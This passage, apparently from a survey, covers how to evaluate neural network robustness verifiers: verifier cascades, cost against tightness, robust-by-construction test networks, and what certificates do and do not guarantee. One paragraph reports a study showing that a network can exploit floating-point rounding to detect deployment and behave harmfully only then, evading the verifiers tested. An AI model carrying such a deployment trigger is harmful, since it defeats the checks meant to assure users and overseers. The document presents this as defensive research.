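| CROWN-IBP | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepZ | 69.8% | 12.4% |
| CROWN | 74.0% | 46.7% |

IBP and hBox have the best single results, but CROWN-IBP's results depend least on how the network was trained. But all five networks had certified training, so a proper test would add some with adversarial training. The networks must also be robust, because a verifier shouldn't be penalized for failing to certify inputs that have counterexamples.

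A cascade of verifiers can't certify an input that all its members fail on, so its certification performance can depend on how the network was trained. On three of the adversarially trained networks in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a cascade of all 17 verifiers would have certified no inputs if each had kept the same time limit. Maleki and colleagues nevertheless call their cascade "model-agnostic" and say that its certification performance doesn't depend on training.

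### Cost and range of application

Fazlyab and colleagues judge a method on three things: how tight its bounds are, how much computation it needs, and how many kinds of network it can handle. They point out that these goals conflict and the best balance depends on the application. Training needs fast bounds because it computes them repeatedly, while a one-off safety check can use slower, tighter ones. Their own verifier describes each activation function with quadratic inequalities, and the user can include more of them to get a tighter bound, which takes more computation.

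A single score tends to hide at least one of three things: the quality of the bounds, the running time, or which networks a method can handle. A tightness table leaves out unsupported networks, while a count of solved instances treats them as failures, just like timeouts. Reports should therefore list unsupported networks separately and plot bound quality against running time.

Kaulen and colleagues put more weight on how much compute verification takes. They want researchers to use certified training to produce networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images. One reason is that shorter limits were enough to tell training methods apart. They also worry that compute-heavy evaluations will restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters.

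The experiments support using short time limits to compare methods, but they don't show that the extra proofs found with longer limits are worthless. At the smaller CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, the networks with the highest certified accuracy still depend on branch and bound for many of their proofs.

The best argument for fast verification is that a deployed system has to run the verifier on each new image to find out whether that image can be certified. Certified accuracy gives only the share of test images that the verifier can certify. If a camera produces ten images a second, a single verifier has a tenth of a second for each. IBP could often meet that limit, but a method that may need 1,000 seconds is too slow.

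### Problems with known answers

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the competition generally has to score verifiers without knowing the right answers beforehand. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that developers should instead test verifiers on networks that are robust by construction and whose difficulty can be adjusted.

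One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons that receive the same value s but add different constants to it. With constants of 0.5 and −0.5, the difference

ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s − 0.5)

is never negative. But if s ranges from −1 to 1, a verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately can't prove this. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5, and the best possible linear bounds give −0.125. A network whose margin is 0.1 plus the average of many such differences is therefore always robust, but linear bounds put its margin at −0.025.

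Branch and bound can close this gap, but with 100 pairs whose values of s vary independently, some branches need splits in at least 21 pairs before the bound rises above zero. A relaxation that treats each pair jointly proves the result immediately. If a verifier fails on this network, the developer has a good idea of what to fix, which a timeout on a CIFAR-10 image doesn't provide.

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers in this way and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. But their constructions produce only robust instances, so a faulty verifier that always reported a proof would get a perfect score. Evaluators therefore also need a test with hidden counterexamples, such as SoundnessBench. Networks built by hand may also differ a lot from trained ones, so the results are better for diagnosing a verifier than for predicting how many real images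 it will certify.

### Whether certificates measure what users need

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that today's certificates make deployed systems secure. They point out that a certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same nearby, so a wrong prediction can have one too. A classifier that always answers "cat" never changes its prediction, so it can get a certificate for every image. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so this classifier would score 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where the labels are known. In deployment the correct label is unknown, and a certificate can't show that the answer is right.

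A certificate also can't show whether someone has already altered the image, but it can still offer some protection. Suppose the attacker changed each pixel by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the altered image at ε. The original image must then lie inside the certified box, so the network gives both images the same label, though that label may be wrong. This protection no longer holds if the attacker can make changes larger than ε, which is the case that worries Cullen and colleagues.

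A system that rejects uncertified images has another weakness. An attacker with budget ε can't change the label of an image that is robust at ε, but may be able to move the image so close to a decision boundary that the system rejects it. To guarantee robustness at ε around every image the attacker could produce, the network must be robust at 2ε around the original. Certified accuracy at ε can therefore overstate how many images the system will accept under attack.

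Cullen and colleagues also question whether results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet carry over to the data that users have. They add that a radius means little without context, because a radius of 2 could contain every other image in a dataset or none of them. Measuring the distances between images of different classes would help users interpret the radius. They also ask researchers to report computing time, resource requirements and how well each method runs in parallel.

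They consider the reply that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if not fully secure. They accept this but think the word "guarantee" encourages users to neglect other protections. Their criticism is a convincing warning about what people infer from certificates. It is a weaker objection to certified accuracy as a research measure, because a network that fails under tiny pixel changes has a real weakness, whatever other attacks are possible.

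Certificates also have the advantage of being easy to refute. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes that a single counterexample within the certified radius disproves a certified claim. One adversarial example can't refute a reported accuracy under attack, since that figure already allows for some failures. Readers can check certificates this way only if they know which images the verifier certified, so papers should publish the verdict for each image along with the percentage.

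Rounding also makes verification harder, because a deployed network's output depends on the order and precision of its arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because a single-precision number can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can build a network that uses such differences to detect when it is deployed and behaves harmfully only then. All the verifiers they tested missed networks of this kind.

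Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution. In the meantime, developers should record the hardware, software and numerical precision, and run attacks on the deployed program. If nobody has tampered with the network, rounding is most likely to matter when the proved margin is very close to zero, so reporting the smallest proved margin is also useful.

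### Matching the measure to the claim

The table lists the measure that best supports each of four common claims. The entries under "Report at least" are minimum requirements.

| Claim | Measure | Hold fixed | Report at least | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This relaxation is better | Lower bounds on the margin, or certified radii; a proof of dominance if there is one | Weights, inputs, budgets and intermediate bounds | Results for each input at several budgets, a reference value and running time | Assuming the same order on networks with different training or depth |
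| This tool decides more | Number of instances decided | Instances, time limits and hardware cost | Proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, errors and incorrect results, each counted separately | Reading the share solved as a certified accuracy |
| This training method is better | Certified and clean accuracy together, compared over a range of settings | Data, architecture, budget, final verifier, time limit and amount of tuning | Accuracy under attack, timeouts, variation between seeds and which images guided the tuning | Crediting the method with gains from tuning or a stronger verifier |
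| This deployed network is safe to this budget | Certified accuracy on fresh, representative images; a separate certificate for any input that needs a guarantee | Exact weights, preprocessing, type of perturbation, numerical precision, software and hardware | Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, the verdict for each image, timeouts and sample size | Treating a test-set percentage as a guarantee for every new input or every kind of attack |
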